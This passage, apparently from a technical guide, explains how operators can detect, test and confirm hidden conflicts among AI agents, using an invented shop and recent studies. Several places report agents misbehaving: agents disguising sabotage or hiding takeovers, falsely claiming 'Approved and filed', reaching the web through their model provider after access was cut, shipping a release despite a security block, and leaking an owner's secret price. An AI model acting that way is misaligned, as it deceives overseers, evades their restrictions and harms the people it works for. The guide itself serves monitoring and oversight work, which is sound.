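For example, suppose the server count alternates between 8 and 12 and changes 36 times in a day, with Scaler making every increase and Saver every cut. Each of the 35 changes after the first undoes the other agent's work. If the shop keeps the sequence of values but assigns the agents' names at random, about 18 of the 35 changes will undo the other agent's work, and the rest will undo the same agent's own work. The real log's count of 35 is well above 18, but a planned hand-over that alternates in the same way would produce the same count.

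The operator can test a null model on pairs that cannot affect each other, such as the agents of two unrelated customers on a hosting platform. About 5% of these pairs should have a p-value below 0.05. If 20% do, the null model does not preserve something the agents have in common. Using records from the same weeks helps, because comparing one agent's March records with another's April records would hide any outages and updates that affected both.

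### Planting known conflicts

Checking alarms can't reveal conflicts that raised no alarm. To measure recall, the operator needs conflicts that it already knows about, and it can create some in a test copy of the system. The four checks that the builders of *ClashBench* applied to each of their cases are a good way to confirm that a planted conflict is real. If the shop wanted Backup to block Report, it would confirm that:

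1. Report finishes its task when the lock is free.
2. Backup works properly and really does hold the lock.
3. Report is delayed or fails while Backup holds the lock.
4. Report recovers once Backup releases it.

For example, the checks rule out a Report that was already broken. They cover harm in only one direction, so the shop should run them in both directions for two agents that hinder each other, such as Scaler and Saver.

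The shop should plant several kinds of conflict and calculate recall for each. Suppose it plants ten of each kind, and the detector finds 10 frequent reverts, 4 monthly reverts, 9 lock waits and 1 side effect. Overall recall is 60%, but it would have been 100% if the shop had planted only frequent reverts. Ten of each kind is also a small sample, since finding nine out of ten is consistent with a true recall between about 55% and nearly 100%.

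Someone other than the detector's developer should plant the conflicts, because conflicts planted by the developer will probably resemble the patterns the detector already looks for. Axelsson noted that in a large test of intrusion detectors, recall fell sharply on types of attack that were new to the detectors.

The test copy should also include runs with no planted conflict. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults such as slow tools and misdirected requests in five multi-agent systems. They produced 250 faulty runs and 25 clean ones, paired each faulty run with a clean run of the same input, and hid the labels from the tested models. The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, recognised 22 of the 25 clean runs as clean but correctly named the fault in only 24.8% of the faulty ones. These faults came from the environment, not other agents, so the figures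 don't predict how well the model would find conflicts.

Their audit is also worth copying. It compared every faulty run with its clean partner to check whether the planted fault had left the expected sign. Ordinary variation often hid an added delay of 15 seconds in messages between agents, with measured differences ranging from −3 to +26 seconds. A detector may therefore miss such a fault because the run shows no sign of it.

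Twenty-five clean runs are far too few to measure the low false-alarm rates that a large fleet needs. If 25 independent trials produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, an operator would need about 6,000 clean trials with no false alarms.

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest system for generating conflicts and uses it to build 600 test rounds with known answers. The rounds use workplace scenarios with conflicting reports, locked resources and outdated information. These ready-made conflicts would save work, but they are a poor fit here. The instructions tell the tested agent about the contradiction, so nothing is hidden. The other agents' messages are written in advance, so those agents can't respond to what the tested agent does. There are also no conflict-free rounds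 for measuring false alarms.

The test results suggest one realistic conflict to plant. Even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 failed more than 58% of the closing actions, often because they did not release a shared lock. The shop could have Backup keep its lock after finishing and see whether the search detects that Report is waiting.

There doesn't seem to be a standard test yet for detectors of hidden conflicts. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling simultaneous access by agents, calls for benchmarks that measure whether agents notice conflicts from signs such as failed writes, and how much work the conflicts waste. But those benchmarks would test the agents themselves, not a search of their logs.

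### Estimating misses from two detectors

An operator can also estimate the number of missed conflicts by comparing two detectors, without planting any conflicts. Suppose people check the alarms and confirm 30 conflicts from one detector and 24 from another, including 18 that both found. The first detector found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all conflicts, the total is 30 / 0.75 = 40. Together the detectors found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different conflicts, so both missed about 4. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

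The estimate depends heavily on the overlap between the lists. If 15 conflicts were on both lists instead of 18, the estimated total would be 48 and the number missed would rise from 4 to 9. Unconfirmed alarms also distort the estimate, because a false alarm on only one list looks like a real conflict that the other detector missed.

The calculation assumes that the two detectors find conflicts independently of each other. Suppose both look only for events on shared objects, and the fleet also has 20 conflicts in which one agent slows another through a side effect. Neither detector can find these, so the lists and the estimate stay the same. The true total is 60, and the detectors missed 24 conflicts rather than the estimated 4.

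A milder form of the same problem is common, because some conflicts are easier for every detector to find. Suppose there are 30 obvious conflicts and 30 faint ones, and two detectors each find 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the faint ones. Each detector finds 30 conflicts, about 20 of which the other also finds. The estimated total is about 44, while the true total is 60.

The formula can also overestimate the total if the detectors specialise. If one finds mainly reverts and the other mainly lock waits, they may share only two conflicts, and the formula would give a total of 360. The operator should compare detectors that use different evidence but can find the same kinds of conflict, such as a search for reverts and a language model that reads samples of the log. The operator should also estimate each kind of conflict separately and treat each estimate as a minimum, because both detectors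 will usually find the same obvious cases, which lowers the estimate.

### Comparing the methods and choosing an order

The costs in the last row are rough guesses for one alarm in a well-kept log.

| | Direct rules | Network inference | Interaction matrices | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Agent, object, states and result for every event | Exact times of actions, and a record of shared triggers | Each agent's results, with many disturbances | A baseline from before the conflict |
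| Finds | Reverts, waits, refusals and undercutting | Links between agents that share no object | How much one agent's work reduces another's | Changes that follow a new agent, model or instruction |
| Misses | Side effects, and patterns that nobody has described | Effects on agents that rarely act | Effects that vary with the time of day or involve three agents | Conflicts that were already in the baseline |
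| Typical false alarm | A planned hand-over or harmless overlap | Two agents with the same trigger | An entry with the wrong sign | A sales campaign |
| Cost of checking | Minutes, to read the events | Hours, to trace the chain of effects | Days, to pause one of the agents | Minutes to hours, to find out what changed |

A detection rule can raise false alarms even when it is implemented correctly. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* gives computer-checked proofs that its detectors flag exactly the patterns in their definitions, but its rule for outdated values can't show that an agent would have acted differently with the new value. According to *CoAgent*, most overlaps between what one agent reads and another writes don't affect the reading agent's plan. For instance, if one agent scans a log file and another then adds a line to it, the first agent's plan is usually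 still sound.

Direct rules should still come first. They need no baseline and little computing, and each alarm points to specific events that a person can read in minutes. They also have the best record on false alarms in the closest comparison available, Axelsson's review of intrusion detectors. The best detectors that looked for known patterns came close to the false-alarm rate he considered necessary, while the anomaly detectors had rates at least ten times too high. That comparison is over 25 years old and included very few anomaly detectors, so it is only modest support.

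Anomaly detection should come next, with a baseline recorded after the operator has fixed the conflicts that the rules found. The detector can then run continuously to check for conflicts that begin when somebody adds or changes an agent.

Network inference is best used only on agents that perform poorly for no obvious reason. Suppose 10 of the 200 agents keep missing their targets and the rules don't reveal why. Testing each of the 10 for effects from the other 199 agents takes 1,990 tests, compared with 39,800 for testing every pair in both directions. These tests are also more likely to find real conflicts, because something is already holding those 10 agents back.

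Interaction matrices come last because they need the most data and the most assumptions. Most operators need only take the few pairs still under suspicion and compare one agent's output with and without the other. If the log contains no period when one of them was off, the operator will have to pause an agent to make that comparison.

An operator with a specific complaint can skip the earlier checks. For example, if Scaler's pages slow down every day at noon and nothing else has changed the server count, the shop can go straight to checking when the other agents do their work.

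## What logs cannot show and how to test for it

All the methods so far start from recorded events. But a conflict can also prevent events, or cause them where the operator keeps no log. The table lists six such gaps in the logs, with examples from the invented shop.

| Gap | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gives up | After a month of time-outs, Report stops asking for the database lock | Better logging of jobs that were due, then an experiment to find the reason |
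| Work never attempted | Report leaves out one storefront's sales because it assumes nobody has the file | Better logging of what each job should contain |
| Actions on systems the operator doesn't log | Price-A and Price-B use up the same budget at an outside advertising company | The advertising company's records |
| Private state at another firm | A supplier's agent refuses an order although it has the stock | The supplier's records |
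| Actions recorded under the wrong agent | Report's sub-agent deletes files using Backup's password | Better logging, with separate credentials |
| Stated purposes that differ from effects | Saver reports removing idle servers, and the pages slow down | Better logging of results, then an experiment to confirm the cause |

### Agents that stop trying

An agent that has given up looks much like one with nothing to do. In Anthropic's experiment with incompatible tasks, some episodes ended when all but one agent gave up, and a log that started after that point would show no conflict.

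*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, each with its own files, credentials and instructions. In one run, only one agent could reach the internet. Its built-in browsing tool refused two requests, so the agent told the others that it had no access. It never tried an ordinary command-line request, which worked for a different agent in a similar run. The team failed the task, and the only trace of the cause was two refusals with no further attempts. An operator who ranked agents by their number of refusals would probably overlook the problem.

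The agent's user may not know the reason either. Bau Lab (2026) describes an agent called Quinn that returned truncated error messages with no explanation when its model's content restrictions blocked a task. An agent blocked by a conflict with another agent could leave the same kind of trace, though no other agent was involved in Quinn's case.

Work that no agent attempts leaves even less evidence in the logs. In one of the legal tasks that Shekkizhar and colleagues set, the lead agent listed an expert report as "not provided". Another agent in its directory had the report, but the lead agent never asked for it. The finished memo still scored 0.75 out of 1. Lead agents running in Codex sent no messages in 46 of the legal runs and never mentioned the other agents in those runs.

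The shop can catch missing work by listing the jobs due each day and recording an event for every job that doesn't finish. The list would show that Report has stopped, but someone would still have to find out why.

### Misleading records

In another run, the experimenters had cut off every agent's web access, but one agent found the answer online anyway. It could still reach the company that ran its language model, and that company's service could search the web. The search would appear in the model provider's records, but a log of the agent's ordinary web requests would contain only failures.

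Shekkizhar and colleagues also found final records that nobody could trace to the instruction that authorised the action. Giving each agent its own credentials and linking every action to its authorisation would prevent most of this. The operator has to record that link when the action happens, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

An agent's own account can be wrong even when the log names the right agent. One agent in a contract negotiation reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval on file. Similarly, CyberBot II's edit summaries did not always match the effects of its edits, some agents in *ClashBench* did not report their takeovers, and some agents in Anthropic's experiment disguised their sabotage.

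An operator can compare each claim with the state of the object it describes afterwards. But gaps in the log can make an honest agent look dishonest. Shekkizhar and colleagues automatically flagged any claim without a recorded action to support it. Missing records could trigger false flags, so people verified the flags by hand.

### *Worse Together*

Anderson warns that a group of agents may be hard to monitor even if each member is easy to monitor. One reason is that a log records only what happened, not how much better the group might have done. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study for the Anthropic Fellows Program, measured that difference by comparing teams that had one agent per user with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user. The study made this comparison in 77 scenarios across four environments, using up to five models.

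- **Token budget:** 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of language-model use that is too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue:** Four users each want a code fix merged before a release deadline, and their agents share one or two machines for testing.
- **Clinic:** Urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, so each new appointment means moving somebody else's.
- **Personal assistant:** Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a specific request.

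The table gives percentages for Claude Opus 5 and then Claude Sonnet 5. The teams in it could exchange messages.

| Environment | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 |
| Merge queue | Value of merged fixes, compared with the best possible | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84 / 74 | 71 / 65 |
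| Personal assistant | Final order or booking honours the request | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

The group did worse with separate agents in all four environments. Without messages, the token-budget teams reached only 7% and 2% of the best possible value, and the personal assistants rarely honoured the request.

A search for interference would have missed much of this loss. In the token-budget environment, Opus 5 agents never stopped or shrank another user's job without consent, yet their teams achieved less than half as much as the coordinator. GPT and Qwen agents interfered in this way 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Episodes with interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, so an operator who flagged interference would often have flagged the better runs.

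Some of the lower scores coincided with inactivity. When team size rose from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the merge queue, the agents did act, but they merged fixes in a poor order. They put the more valuable fix first in only 19–49% of pairs, compared with 97–100% for the coordinator. Each merge would still look like a success in the log.

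Message logs can also show that a request was sent to an agent when it never entered that agent's working context. In the personal-assistant episodes that ended with an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request 94–99% of the time, but the request had entered that agent's context in only 47–67% of episodes. Agents honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it had entered their context, and 19–36% of the time when it hadn't. Operators therefore need to record when a message enters an agent's context as well as when it is sent.

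The clinic results were more mixed. When patients gave all their information in one call, teams running GPT-5.6 Terra did about as well as the coordinator (89.6% against 89.9%). Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%). When these teams missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had often booked the patient for a later day, which would look like an ordinary appointment in the calendar.

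These gaps reflect more than conflict, because the coordinator received every user's request in one place, which gave it better information and made it easier to set priorities. Paliskara and colleagues also made the resources scarce on purpose, so the size of the losses may not be typical of deployed agents. Still, the results show that a large loss can stay hidden until someone compares the group with an alternative.

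*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) also compared teams of agents with single agents, in this case on safety. Agents in teams were less likely to check for failures of the whole system, and more likely to ignore problems or deflect responsibility for them. The gap between teams and single agents showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another, so upgrading to a more capable model may not solve the problem.

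Operators can run simple comparisons themselves. Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026) gives an example with extensions, which are tools and instructions that developers add to a coding agent. One extension improves results by 15% and another by 12%, but together they improve results by only 10%. An operator who compared the pair only with a no-extension baseline would see the 10% gain and might miss that either extension works better alone.

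The shop could give a single agent both Scaler's and Saver's instructions and run it on a test copy, using a recorded day of visitors. If the pages stay as fast and the agent uses fewer server-hours, the difference is a rough estimate of how many server-hours the conflict wastes.

### What each side could see

Shekkizhar and colleagues sorted the failures in their runs into 20 types, which fall into four groups: finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct. In the cases below, each agent had only part of the evidence.

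| Case | What one agent could see | What the other could see | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order for eight tents | The shopper's agent had a public dispatch list that included the tent, and the merchant's claim that only two were left | The merchant's agent had a record of 40 in stock | No purchase |
| Disputed delivery | The platform's agent had two different tracking numbers, and the seller's claim that the postcode matched the order | The seller's agent had a record with a different postcode | The platform held the $428 instead of refunding the buyer |
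| Software release | The security agent had a warning about a malicious package, but no list of the packages in the release | The release agent had the list, and private instructions to cover up the problem | The security agent filed a "block", and the release agent shipped anyway |

The shopper's agent noticed the contradiction and questioned it, then accepted the merchant's answer. The shopper's log would end with an item out of stock, which would not look much like a conflict. No agent in any of the runs fetched a document or queried a source again to check another agent's factual claim.

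Two agents' records of a deal can match even when the agents missed a better one. In 73 of 175 valid contract negotiations, both sides filed the same agreement although another deal would have left at least one of them better off and neither worse off. The researchers knew this because they had designed the negotiations and knew the best possible result. Two real firms would have to share their private valuations to find out whether they had missed a better deal.

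The study is better evidence that these failures exist than of how common they are. Automated tools did much of the labelling, with human checks, and Shekkizhar and colleagues make no claims about rates.

### Privacy limits on logs

An investigator can ask the other firm for its records, but sharing them may expose secrets, which agents often include in their messages. Shekkizhar and colleagues found agents pasting whole files into messages when a single fact would have been enough. While confirming a lease, one seller's agent revealed its owner's lowest acceptable price, $350,000, despite instructions not to. An operator who forwarded that conversation to an investigator would spread the secret further.

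Asking for a specific fact is safer than asking for the log. In the delivery dispute, the platform could have asked the carrier whether the parcel's postcode matched the order, and an answer of "no" would have supported a refund without revealing the other address. Exchanging hashes offers little protection for such short values, because there are at most 100,000 five-digit postcodes and anyone could hash them all and look for a match. To compare longer records, the parties can give them to an auditor they both trust.

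An operator should also limit how much its own staff read. Most of the searches in earlier sections need only the agent, object, time, state and result, so staff can run them on those fields and open the full transcripts only for suspicious stretches. Even these fields may be sensitive on a marketplace, where a seller's price changes could reveal its strategy to a rival. Contracts and data-protection law may limit access and sharing, so the operator should decide who may read what before it has an urgent case.

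Studying logs in aggregate exposes less private information. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving analysis to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. A hosting company could use similar totals to see whether refusals are rising. But totals omit the order of events and the identity of the agents, so they couldn't show that Saver had undone Scaler's change at 09:20.

### Confirming a suspected conflict

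The four checks for planted conflicts also work for a suspected one, and the shop can run them on Report and Backup in one evening. An unexpected result from any check points to a different explanation.

| Check | Result that supports a conflict | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Run Report with the lock free | Report finishes | Report is broken |
| Start Backup and ask the database who holds the lock | Backup is working and holds it | Backup has crashed, or another program has the lock |
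| Run Report again | Report waits or times out | The two can share the database |
| Release the lock and run Report once more | Report finishes | Something else failed in the meantime, or Backup did lasting damage |

Report's instructions, language model and data have to stay the same throughout. Otherwise the shop can't tell whether the lock or a change in one of these made the difference.

The last check is easy to skip, but it rules out coincidences. Suppose the database company starts maintenance just as Backup takes the lock. Report would fail the third check for a reason unrelated to Backup, and it would probably still fail after Backup released the lock.

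One pass may be enough to test for a lock, because the result should be nearly the same every time. When one agent only slows another, more passes are needed because a single slow run could be due to chance. *ClashBench* recommends repeated paired trials for stronger claims about cause.

A successful check can also point to the wrong agent if the system is overloaded. Microsoft suggests removing one extension at a time from a failing combination, and the same approach works for agents. If Report recovers only when Backup stops, the two probably conflict. If it recovers when any one of the busy agents stops, the shop needs more capacity or fewer agents at that hour.

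### Designing a pause test

A pause test stops one agent for a while to see whether another's results improve. Suppose Report finishes 35 jobs an hour alongside Backup, the shop suspects it would finish 50 alone, and the hourly count has a standard deviation of 10. The number of hours needed in each condition is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference the shop wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The result is 2 × 7.84 × (10/15)², or about 7, so the shop needs about seven hours with Backup running and seven with it paused. It should plan on eight or nine of each if it has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few hours.

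| Report's output with Backup running | Difference from 50 | Hours needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 7 |
| 40 | 10 | 16 |
| 45 | 5 | 63 |
| 48 | 2 | 392 |

Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the hours of testing needed, so a pause test suits large effects. Detecting a 4% loss would take more than a month of round-the-clock testing.

The formula also assumes that the hours are independent, but a busy hour usually follows another busy hour. If neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.5 that fades steadily with distance, and the shop runs each condition in one long stretch, it needs about three times as many hours, or 21 per condition. With a correlation of 0.8, it needs about nine times as many, or 63.

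The shop would get a better test by switching more often and comparing similar periods. On each of seven days, it could choose two periods with similar demand and toss a coin to decide in which one to pause Backup. If pausing has no effect, the chance that all seven days favour the same condition is 1 in 64. The shop should fix the number of days in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look convincing produces more false alarms.

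The coin matters because bad results often improve on their own. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed personal-assistant episodes without changing anything, the new run honoured the request 45.5% of the time with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5. Blocking the final order until the agent had read its messages raised these rates to 73.1% and 62.3%. Without the plain reruns, the Opus 5 gain would have looked like 73 points instead of about 28. The shop would likewise overestimate the effect of pausing Backup if it did so only after Report had a bad night.

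#### Carry-over and adaptation

Pausing Backup can affect the hours that follow. If Backup normally finishes 30 jobs an hour, a two-hour pause leaves 60 jobs waiting. Backup may then use the lock more than usual while it catches up, which makes Report's output with Backup running look worse than it normally is. The shop should wait after each switch before measuring. It should also check Report's total for the whole day, because Report may lose during the catch-up what it gained during the pause.

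Agents may also change their behaviour with experience. If Report remembers a month of time-outs, it may not ask for the lock even when Backup is paused, and the shop would wrongly clear Backup. Restarting Report with the same fresh memory before every period would avoid this, but the shop would then be testing a Report that has not yet learned to give up. Price-A might develop a new strategy after several days without Price-B, so a long pause would measure what it learns as well as the immediate reaction that a short pause measures.

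#### The harm of pausing

Pausing an agent also stops its useful work. With Saver paused, the pages might get faster while the hosting bill rises, so the shop has to measure both before deciding whether the extra speed is worth the extra cost. The direct cost can be small. If Saver would have removed four servers at $0.50 an hour each, fourteen hours of pauses cost $28.

Pausing Backup is riskier because a database failure could destroy new orders. The shop should make a full copy first, limit each pause to two hours, and agree on who can end the test early. It could also move Backup to another time or slow it down, as Google's engineers did with suspected programs. For agents that must never stop, testing on a copy of the system is safer.

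A marketplace usually can't pause a seller's agent without the seller's consent. It can look for times when the agent was off anyway, but these are weaker evidence than a randomly scheduled pause because an outage may have stopped other agents as well.

### Questions for the owners

Once a test confirms that one agent hinders another, the operator has to find out from the people responsible why this happens. Two questions distinguish the main possible reasons.

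1. **Did each agent do what its owner wanted?** If not, the cause is a bug, as with CyberBot II, and the owner should repair the agent.
2. **Could both owners get what they want at the same time?** If so, the agents differ only in procedure, and the owners need to agree on one. If not, their aims are incompatible, and somebody has to choose between them or divide the resource.

Report and Backup differ in procedure, because both owners can have their jobs finished by morning if the jobs start at different times. In another example, from Microsoft, an extension tells a coding agent to use version 3 of a software kit while the team's instructions require version 2. The agent may follow either instruction, and its choice can change between runs. A log might therefore show the problem one day and not the next, so the operator should compare the instructions as well as the results.

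Price-A and Price-B have incompatible aims, because they can't both be the cheapest. Scaler and Saver are a borderline case, because their conflict could end if the owner set a target, such as loading pages within two seconds at the lowest possible cost. If no number of servers meets both the speed target and the budget, the owner has to relax one of them.

Clear priorities can help a lot. In the merge queue in *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent, told every agent the release manager's order of priority, and had the lead drop the last fix. These teams reached 97% of the best possible value, more than the coordinator did, but the test had only five episodes per scenario. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the priority order alone. Adding a lead agent doesn't always help. In the personal-assistant environment, giving one sole control of the final order worked no better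 than a plain rerun.

Sometimes the owners can't answer the questions because nobody knows who has the authority to decide. LaPosta's *Conflict as Telemetry for Illegible AI* treats repeated conflict as a sign of this problem. He proposes tracing each decision to a specific owner, recording the reasons for it, and testing whether the team can reverse it. He recommends that the team rethink its approach if the time needed to explain a decision hasn't fallen by 30% after two rounds. LaPosta doesn't present results for this procedure, and he expects it to help least when the underlying problem is a shortage of resources.

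Before changing anything, the operator should show both owners the same short list of events and ask each one separately what should have happened. If Scaler's owner wants twelve servers at 09:20 and Saver's owner wants eight, better code won't resolve their disagreement. If both want ten, the shop can write that number into both agents' instructions and repeat the test.
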